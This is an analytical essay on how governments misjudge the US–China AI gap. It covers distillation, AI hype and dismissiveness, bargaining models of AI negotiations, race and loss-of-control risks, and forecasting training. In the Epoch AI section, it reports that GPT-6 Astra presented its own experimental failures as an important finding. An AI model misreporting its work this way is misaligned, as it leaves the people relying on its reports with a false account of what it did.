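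Several people who have studied K3 closely think copying was not the main reason for its quality. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little, and that Moonshot solved many of the same problems as its American competitors. Moonshot reports that changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor in turning computing power into ability. Chinese companies also have fewer customers to serve, so they can devote more of their limited computing power to training. Interconnects is written by someone who has built open models and opposes heavy restrictions on them, so he has a stake in this argument. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has the opposite stake but also doubts that distillation can explain away K3's performance.

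The LessWrong essay takes a middle position. It says distillation from Anthropic's models is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it, and attributes many of K3's gains to its size. It also passes on a hypothesis about why K3 is weak at hacking. Anthropic's Fable 5 refuses hacking tasks, so a model that learned largely from Fable's answers would learn little about them. The British and American results fit this hypothesis, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less work into hacking or K3 struggled with long tasks of any kind. GLM-5.2 shows the reverse pattern, since CAISI judged it to be four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

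Anthropic's figures show how much material Chinese companies allegedly took, but not how much their models improved as a result. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models. The crackdown on distillation might provide weaker evidence. If Chinese models fell further behind soon after losing access, copying had probably helped them a good deal. But Ahmed lists the crackdown alongside export controls and China's still-maturing chip industry, so it would be hard to say which had caused a wider gap.

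Even without distillation, catching up is usually cheaper than inventing something new, because the follower knows what works. A country can therefore be very good at following without being ready to lead, and China's progress so far is stronger evidence that it can follow than that it can lead. Interconnects argues that K3 should still raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead.

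It can be reasonable to discount a rival's progress because of copying when forecasting how good its next model will be, especially if the United States manages to stop the copying. But how a Chinese model learned to attack a network doesn't affect what it can do today, so an official who rates its current abilities lower because they were partly copied will underestimate the present threat.

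## Do governments overrate or underrate AI itself?

An official who knows exactly how many months Chinese AI is behind American AI could still misjudge relative power if he is wrong about what AI can do. He might overrate AI relative to the evidence (AI hype) or underrate it (AI dismissiveness). The American military has often expected too much, too soon, from new weapons, while several prominent forecasts underestimated AI. This evidence doesn't directly measure what governments believe about AI.

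### What the American military expected from new weapons

In 1966 the secretary of the army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of defending the country against nuclear missiles. The army opened one missile-defence site in 1975, then closed it within months because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) describes several such cases and concludes that the United States is often too optimistic about new military technology in the short term.

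The US Navy's rail gun used electricity instead of explosives to fire shells at more than five times the speed of sound. Officials and contractors called it revolutionary. The navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. The barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships couldn't supply enough electrical power.

The airborne laser, mounted on a modified Boeing 747, was supposed to destroy missiles just after launch. Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the air force, suggested it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, pointed out that using it would require a fleet of 747s to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. Even if the laser had worked perfectly, it might still have been of little use in a war. The Pentagon mothballed it in 2011.

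Lin attributes this optimism to psychology, culture and organisation. People tend to ask whether they can believe welcome evidence, but whether they must believe unwelcome evidence. Programmes with poor first results also rarely get started, so early evidence is usually favourable and officials who make up their minds early tend to be optimistic. The cultural causes include the military's "can-do" ethos and a widespread belief that radar and the atomic bomb won the Second World War. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, said a shield against Soviet missiles was so desirable that the country would find solutions to any problem, but the shield programme spent tens of billions of dollars and never deployed a weapon.

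The organisational cause is competition for money. A manager whose programme may lose its funding has good reason to sound optimistic, whatever he believes, and outsiders can't tell whether he means it.

Lin's examples don't show how common the error is, because he picked technologies that people had called revolutionary and did not count the programmes that delivered what they promised. And because the military funds the proposals that look most promising, some would disappoint even if the estimates were unbiased.

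Lin thinks people make the opposite mistake about the long term. He cites Amara's Law, the futurist Roy Amara's saying that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In 1977 government auditors criticised GPS because its intended users had not formally established that they needed it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Today nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft relies on GPS. But Amara's Law is hard to test because it doesn't define the short or long run, and people remember GPS better than inventions that never became useful.

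### Forecasts that AI overtook

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, subject experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and generalists with strong forecasting records put the chance at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

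The Olympiad result alone is limited evidence of bad forecasting, but Steinhardt's forecasters also underestimated AI progress, and there are earlier examples. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security* that AlphaGo mastered the board game Go in 2016, far earlier than many knowledgeable people had thought possible.

Progress has since become faster than many government planning cycles. In July 2025 the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. A government assessment from mid-2025 that AI couldn't solve most of these problems would have been correct when written and out of date fourteen months later.

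All these examples are tests with clear right answers. Pruet and colleagues note that AI's rapid progress has so far been mainly on such problems, as in mathematics and science. A forecaster could underrate how well AI will score on tests and still overrate how much that performance would help an army or an economy.

### High scores and rejected work

Epoch AI has tried to measure that difference by giving models tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judging the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for revision.

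Some of the mistakes were serious. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A month earlier, the same model had almost completely solved FrontierMath's hardest tier.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including newer ones from both companies. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of test scores. An official who compared only the index would have missed a large difference in how well the two models did this work.

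But these results could make AI look less useful than it is. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch AI drops each task that models master, the test will always consist of tasks they fail. Work that an employer would send back can still save time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks that Fable 5.2 almost matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer but remains well behind them in important parts of it.

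### Was Mythos overhyped?

When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it described a leap in hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that whether the model's abilities were overhyped depended on the skill in question.

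Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measured how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had thought Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at an early version of Mythos, and others because they relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

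The other skill is finding flaws, and here the sceptics had a better case. Among 21 organisations, mostly large ones, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so much of the increase may have come from organisations searching harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

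So Mythos isn't a clear case of hype. The British government also had evidence that didn't come from the company selling the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

Doubts about the tests also soon became outdated. In June, Epoch AI relied partly on a newer hacking test, ExploitBench, because no model was yet close to the maximum score. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on it.

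### Does knowing more about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people's reliance on AI depends on how much they know about it. The study involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

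Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People who scored lowest changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those at the top 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

The curve doesn't show who relied on AI too much, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Its figure for the top of the scale also probably rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The share of changes that were correct is a more useful measure. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, it was about half for those who knew least about AI and nearly 70% for those who knew most.

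Military training might also help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers can't be sure that training was the reason, partly because the public had done the experiment three years earlier.

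Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure may overstate how dismissive they were. It seems to include rounds in which the person's first answer was already correct, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person, but they report 516 rounds for the 236 cadets, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice counted.

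Judging an aircraft with AI advice is also very different from judging what AI will do for a country's power. The people in these experiments learned in the practice rounds how good they were at the task, but a minister gets no practice and may wait years to find out whether he was right.

### What officials hear

There is less evidence about governments themselves, and most of it concerns what people tell them. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, told Pruet and colleagues, who were writing for OpenAI, that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". An official who hears both claims could overrate AI or underrate it.

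Some of the hype comes from companies that want to sell AI to the government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) reports that companies marketed language models to the Pentagon as ready to replace human intelligence analysts, often without properly accounting for the models' tendency to produce false information. Legislators also hear mainly from industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that the 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented technology companies.

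Critics of AI hype can underrate AI. Leach writes that AI models copy rather than learn, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-open mathematical problems.

Clear cases of governments underrating AI are harder to find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticises a decision to move the Pentagon's AI leadership into its research and development office, arguing that this would signal to the military that AI "isn't ready for prime time". Pentagon officials called the move part of an "AI-first push". A reorganisation is weak evidence of what officials believe, so this one doesn't establish that the Pentagon underrated AI.

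The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find targets in drone and satellite images, shows how the same programme could lead governments to either overrate or underrate AI. Lin describes a test of an experimental algorithm that had learned to recognise a missile seen at an angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, and its confidence score for the wrong answers was 90%.

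The Maven Smart System, named after that project, later helped 20 people match the performance of an American targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, according to Kahn and colleagues. American forces reportedly used it extensively in their 2026 war against Iran. Someone who judged military AI by the early test would have underrated it. But finding targets faster doesn't guarantee victory. American forces defeated Iraq's army quickly in 2003 and then struggled against an insurgency.

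### From a view of AI to a view of the rival

Hype or dismissiveness about AI can skew a government's assessment of relative power without changing its estimate of the AI gap. Suppose two countries are evenly matched except that one leads in AI by seven months, and each month of lead adds one percentage point to its chance of winning a war between them, so the leader's true chance is 57%. An official who thinks each month is worth three points will estimate 71%, and one who thinks AI is useless will estimate 50%, although both agree that the gap is seven months.

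Writers disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth. Pruet and colleagues cite essays arguing that rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* doubts that being first will bring the advantages states expect. It compares AI to electricity and the railroad, whose value came from making many other things work better.

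An official's estimate of the gap itself changes when he holds the two countries to different standards. In the same example, suppose each country has an unreleased model three months ahead of its best public one. If an official in the leading country counts his own side's unreleased model but ignores the rival's, he puts the gap at ten months. If he also discounts four months of the rival's progress as copying, he puts it at 14 months.

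If he values each month correctly, he will put his country's chance of winning at 64%, seven points too high. If he also thinks each month is worth three points, he will put it at 92%, 35 points too high. Overrating AI alone would have added 14 points, so the combined error is much larger than the 21 points the two errors would add separately.

American officials made a similar mistake about missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. According to Lin, they assumed in the early 1970s that the Soviet Union couldn't match American miniaturisation for a generation. The Soviets soon built such missiles, and theirs were larger and could carry more warheads. Lin suggests American officials wanted to believe in a lasting lead, though they may simply have had poor information about Soviet engineering.

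Double standards could also make a rival look too strong. Officials see their own country's AI projects run late and fail, but may see a rival's work mainly in polished demonstrations. They might then doubt claims about their own AI while accepting similar claims about the rival's.

| View of own AI | View of rival's AI | Likely effect on the assessment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Hype | The gap stays the same size but seems to matter more | Partly documented: senior American officials say AI could change the balance of power, but nobody knows whether they exaggerate |
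| Hype | Dismissal | A lead looks too large, or a deficit too small | Documented for multiple-warhead missiles, and some commentators credit China's AI progress entirely to theft; conjecture for official estimates of AI |
| Dismissal | Hype | A lead looks too small, or a deficit too large | Conjecture for AI; the missile gap is the closest precedent |
| Dismissal | Dismissal | The gap seems hardly to matter | Documented among some critics of AI; conjecture for governments |

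If Amara's Law holds for AI, an official could overrate AI in the short term and underrate it in the long term. He might rely on AI in next year's war plan before it works well enough, while his ten-year plan omits some of what a rival's AI will be able to do by then.

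## What would a misjudged AI gap do to negotiations?

If the United States and China negotiated limits on AI, each would compare the terms on offer with what it expected from competing without limits. A misjudged AI gap would distort that comparison. The arithmetic for two states disputing a territory also applies to a leader and a follower in AI, who would be dividing the advantages AI brings, for example by agreeing how much computing power each may use. Suppose that if they competed without limits, each side would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the stake through spending, accidents and the risk of war.

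| Leader's estimate of its own chance of prevailing | Follower's estimate of the leader's chance | Least the leader demands | Most the follower concedes | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 | none |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.80 |

As in a territorial dispute, whether a deal exists depends on the difference between the two beliefs. In the first row they differ by 0.25, more than the combined costs of 0.20, so no deal exists. In the last row each side overrates the other, which makes agreement easier.

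Correcting only one side's error can make agreement harder. Suppose the leader in the last row learns that its chance is 0.80, while the follower still puts it at 0.70. The range shrinks from 0.40–0.80 to 0.70–0.80.

### When both sides believe the hype

AI hype can prevent a deal even if both governments believe it. Suppose two countries are evenly matched apart from AI. The leading country's officials think they are ten months ahead because they overlook their rival's unreleased models, while the rival's officials think the gap is three months.

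| What both sides think a month of lead adds to the leader's chance | Leader's estimate | Follower's estimate of the leader's chance | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1 percentage point | 60% | 53% | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| 3 percentage points | 80% | 59% | none |

The two sides disagree by seven months in every row, but this rules out a deal only if they think each month is very valuable. If both thought AI was unimportant, they could ignore the disagreement, though they would also see little reason to negotiate about AI.

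### A disaster that both sides would share

The bargaining model leaves out the possibility that a race ends badly for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI.

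*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race or pause, and includes loss of control. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Adding the same risk to the bargaining example can make a deal possible again. Suppose the leader and follower hold the estimates that ruled out a deal (0.80 and 0.55), a catastrophe would be as bad for each as complete victory would be good, and a settlement would prevent the catastrophe.

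| Who believes in the 15% risk? | Bargaining range |
|---|---|
| Neither side | none |
| Only the follower | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Both sides | 0.43 to 0.87 |

Fear of the danger on one side is enough for a deal, but that side may get worse terms as a result. Even a real danger does not help the two sides agree if neither believes in it.

The two models give different results when both countries think they are level. In the bargaining model, that belief is harmless. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a race is most likely when the countries are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety could then decide who wins. If their model is right, the July 2026 headlines saying that America's lead had vanished could have made restraint harder, even if that claim was false.

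Certainty can also encourage racing in their model. If both states are sure what it takes to build superintelligence and don't fear losing control enough to hold back, the frontrunner becomes confident and the laggard desperate. If they are less sure, neither can count on winning, and a pause looks better to both. Overprecision about AI's future could therefore do harm even if neither government is biased in its own favour. The result depends on the parameter values the researchers chose, and two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

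The bargaining model also leaves out the companies that build the AI, since it assumes that each government can speak for them.

### Waiting for a bigger lead

A leader that expects its advantage to grow has a reason to postpone talks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that Washington offer China a deal once it "becomes clear that the US will decisively win". He expected China to accept limits at that point because it would know it had lost. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him in describing the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others.

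Suppose both sides agree that the leader's chance of prevailing is 0.65 today, so the follower would concede up to 0.75. The leader expects its chance to reach 0.85 in two years and thinks it could then settle for that much. Even if waiting reduces that by 0.05, it expects to end up with 0.80, more than the follower will offer now. If its chance stays at 0.65, it will end up with about 0.60. The leader's overconfidence about the future prevents a deal even though both sides agree about their present strength.

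People disagree about whether a lead in AI compounds or erodes, but both supporters and opponents of talks expect some of America's leverage to fade. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin argues that Washington will have less to bargain with as China develops its own chips and depends less on American technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose negotiated limits altogether, but they cite estimates that control over inputs such as chipmaking tools has a half-life of five to ten years.

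Rendall and colleagues doubt that bargaining from strength would work even if the US lead grew. For it to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unbearable losses. The United States would also have to care about safety once it had won, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

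A follower that dismisses AI can also delay talks, because it sees no reason to concede. If it thinks AI will change little and puts the leader's chance at 0.50, it will give up at most 0.60, but a leader that believes its chance is 0.75 will demand at least 0.65. The follower may take AI more seriously later, but by then the leader may want more.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at a White House summit in September 2026 while Donald Trump resisted curbs, so China did not behave like a dismissive follower. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reluctance looks like delay by a country that expects to stay ahead, but it doesn't show that he overrated the US lead, since he might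 have resisted limits even with an accurate estimate of it.

### When the follower fears what is coming

A follower that overestimates the leader's present strength will usually offer the leader better terms. If it overestimates the leader's future strength, it may instead consider attacking before the leader gains that strength.

Suppose the follower has a 40% chance of prevailing today, so a contest now is worth 0.30 to it after subtracting its expected losses. If it believes its chance will fall to 5% in two years, and that any settlement then will be worth about 0.05, attacking now looks better. If its chance will actually be 35%, it would do better to wait. The leader could promise generous terms later, but the commitment problem makes such promises hard to believe.

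The follower's calculation changes if an attack could lead to nuclear war. In this example, attacking is worse than waiting once the damage to the follower exceeds 0.35 of the stake. A follower that expects only worse terms should then wait, but one that expects the leader to destroy it might still attack.

Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They give reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving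 itself.

Governments that dismiss advanced AI may be less likely to start a preventive war, but they could also neglect the danger of losing control of AI. The lower risk of war may not last, because a government that has dismissed superintelligence for years could change its mind after one alarming intelligence report, with little time left to check the report or negotiate.

Even without a planned preventive war, uncertainty about AI could make a crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. This private information is especially hard to share, because the rival would lose its access by revealing the break-in.

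### Can a leader reassure its rival?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that a perceived threat alone could provoke an attack on the United States, even if AI never gives the country a decisive advantage. They propose that the US government show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

A rival has reason to panic only if it believes that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the previous condition holds. It then sees a 6% chance of disaster. If it overrates the American lead and raises the 40% to 80%, its estimate doubles to 12%. Reassurance that lowers the 30% to 15% brings the estimate back to 6%. Washington could thus offset Beijing's overestimate of its lead by reassuring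 Beijing about its intentions.

Rivals may also overestimate how much of a company's AI the government controls. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered Go.

Reassurance is hard because an aggressive state would want to look restrained too. An expensive gesture of goodwill proves little, since a state planning to dominate others would also pay for one to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. Public promises may not bind a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Intentions can also change with a new president or with the temptation of greater power.

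Patell and Guest see more promise in putting assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its word, but the assets might have to be worth more than world domination. Another possibility is AI that can't or won't help attack other countries. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and China would also need to know that there were no secret models. Either side can give diplomatic assurances it doesn't mean, but regular contact would give Beijing some evidence about American aims and help Washington learn whether Beijing was considering an attack. Patell and Guest don't claim that restraint is the best policy, but they think it is more likely to work if rivals are still unsure what AI can do.

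A country that leads in AI therefore has reasons both to advertise its strength and to play it down. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Beijing believed him and thought the United States was ahead, it might concede more in a negotiation, but it would also have more to fear from losing the race.

### Is China racing, and would it keep a deal?

Dodge and Hochberg think a deal itself is the main danger. They argue that China wants limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain if everyone slowed down. They also expect China to cheat, as Germany did on the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union did on arms control agreements, while American law would make American companies comply. Inspectors could not easily catch violations, because the same model can write legal briefs and phishing campaigns. Dodge and Hochberg advise denying China technology and moving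 as fast as possible.

If they are right, a bargaining range on paper is worthless, because the agreement would not hold. Their point about verification is strong, and Patell and Guest, who favour reassurance, also call verification extremely difficult. But Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence that China plans to cheat on an AI agreement. They treat its interest in limits as part of a plan to gain an advantage, although a government that feared losing control of AI would want limits too. Their alternative also has an enforcement problem, since they admit that existing controls on chips leak badly. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote their section on the state of AI, which contains the arguments about verification and chip controls.)

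Other writers think Washington overstates China's interest in a race. Graylin and JPMorganChase think China is mainly trying to spread useful AI through its economy. Graylin notes that Beijing has required its companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington allowed the sales. That would be an odd choice for a government that wanted to win above all else, though the rule could also be a way to protect Chinese chipmakers. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion in investment, and a secret government programme would be hard for outsiders to detect.

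If China isn't racing, it would give up little by accepting limits on superintelligence, and Washington may be missing an easy deal. Rendall and colleagues also warn that talk of a race could push China into one. American officials would then see China racing and mistakenly conclude that they had been right all along.

### What the 2026 talks covered

No negotiation has yet tested any of these claims. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its worst dangers. The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed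 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

The dialogue doesn't commit either country to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Competition also continued, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

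Washington and Beijing could agree to all this without agreeing on who was ahead. A channel for reporting accidents is useful to both whether the gap is three months or ten. A cap on computing power would be a much better test of how misjudging the gap affects negotiations, because what each side would accept depends on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is.

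## What makes assessments more accurate?

Governments can try to judge relative power better by training officials, prescribing how analysts reason, setting up rival teams, designing fairer tests of AI or asking AI systems for advice. Experiments show that training can make people less overprecise. There is much less evidence that anything improves the judgment of a leader who needs to believe he will win.

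### Two minutes of training

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman describes using his survey of national security officials to test a briefing to reduce overconfidence, which took about two minutes. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been far too certain, saw a graph of the errors, and learned that almost everyone would have scored better with less extreme answers. Another 643 officials took the survey without the briefing.

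The briefed officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. Their answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the others, and Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this extra caution. He surveyed them immediately after the briefing, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

The briefed officials would still have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.250. Even more caution would have made their scores only slightly better than that. When officials in the survey gave a statement a 90% chance, they scored 0.354 on average. If they had said 60% instead, roughly as Friedman recommends, they would have scored 0.246. To do much better, they would have had to know more about which statements were true.

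A gain of this size might not be enough to make a settlement possible in a crisis. Suppose two evenly matched governments each believe they have a 90% chance of winning, and war would bring each of them losses worth 10% of what they are disputing. Their estimates of either side's chance are 80 points apart. If the briefing worked as well on them as on Friedman's officials, each would lower its estimate of its own chance to about 83%. Their estimates would still be 66 points apart, and a deal requires a difference of no more than 20.

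A general warning is also the wrong remedy for analysts who are already too cautious, but an agency that knows its record can correct errors in either direction. Mandel and Barnes found that they could remove much of the Canadian analysts' underconfidence by making the forecasts more extreme afterward. But few agencies collect the necessary data. According to Friedman, American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting it because the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

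### Longer training and teamwork

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence that the benefits of training can last. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course of less than an hour, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates and revise their forecasts as evidence arrived.

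Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year, and were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament. In the first year, the trained group scored 0.38 and the untrained group 0.42, where lower is better. These scores use an older version of the Brier score, in which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50. Even the untrained volunteers did better than that, unlike most of Friedman's officials, but the volunteers could choose their questions and revise their forecasts.

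Forecasters who said they had compared an event with similar past events tended to be more accurate. Making this comparison might help a leader who is too attached to a war plan, because he would have to ask how often such plans succeed. But he would also have to decide which wars count as similar, and if he wanted to fight, he could choose a set with better odds. Singer and Small's count since 1816 suggests that a state that starts a war has a 65 to 70% chance of avoiding defeat, while Lebow's count since 1945 suggests about 20%.

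Working in teams also helped. The volunteers were overconfident by only about 3% on average, and *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that training and teams together reduced this to 1%. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes teams whose members shared information and discussed their reasons. Ministers in a cabinet may not do this if they are afraid to contradict the leader. Friedman also cites research showing that discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme.

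### Do set procedures help?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq, a 2004 American law required intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", procedures meant to stop analysts from jumping to conclusions. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

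Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested this on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to learn the technique in a half-day session and then use it. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man probably belonged to, given each tribe's size and 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke. By the rules of probability, the best answer was the Conda tribe, with a 46% chance.

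| | Analysts using the technique | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished between tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Took account of the size of each tribe | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The technique made analysts more thorough but hardly more likely to be right. They may have ignored the tribes' sizes because the technique includes no guidance on using such figures. Most also departed from the procedure. Only five relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as the technique requires.

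Following the procedure exactly can also lead to the wrong answer. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a rival's army is equally likely to be strong or weak. Four independent reports are each twice as likely if it is strong, and a fifth is four times as likely if it is weak. Together they make it 80% likely that the army is strong. But if he judges that only the fifth report conflicts with either explanation, following the procedure will lead him to conclude that the army is weak.

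The analysts had no stake in the answer and no earlier opinion about the tribes, so this experiment can't show whether the technique works for people who want a particular answer or firmly expect one. The best evidence on bias from taking a side comes from the bargaining study by Babcock and colleagues, in which far fewer pairs failed to settle when students had listed the weaknesses of their own case. A military staff could do something similar by writing down how its plan might fail before estimating its chances. But the students were arguing over a stranger's lawsuit, and a leader who has staked his career on a war may write such a list without believing it.

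### Team B

Another remedy is to give the same evidence to people who expect a different answer. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts examine the secret intelligence behind the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces. A board of private citizens that advised the president had complained that the estimates understated the Soviet threat. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another studied missile accuracy, and a third studied strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

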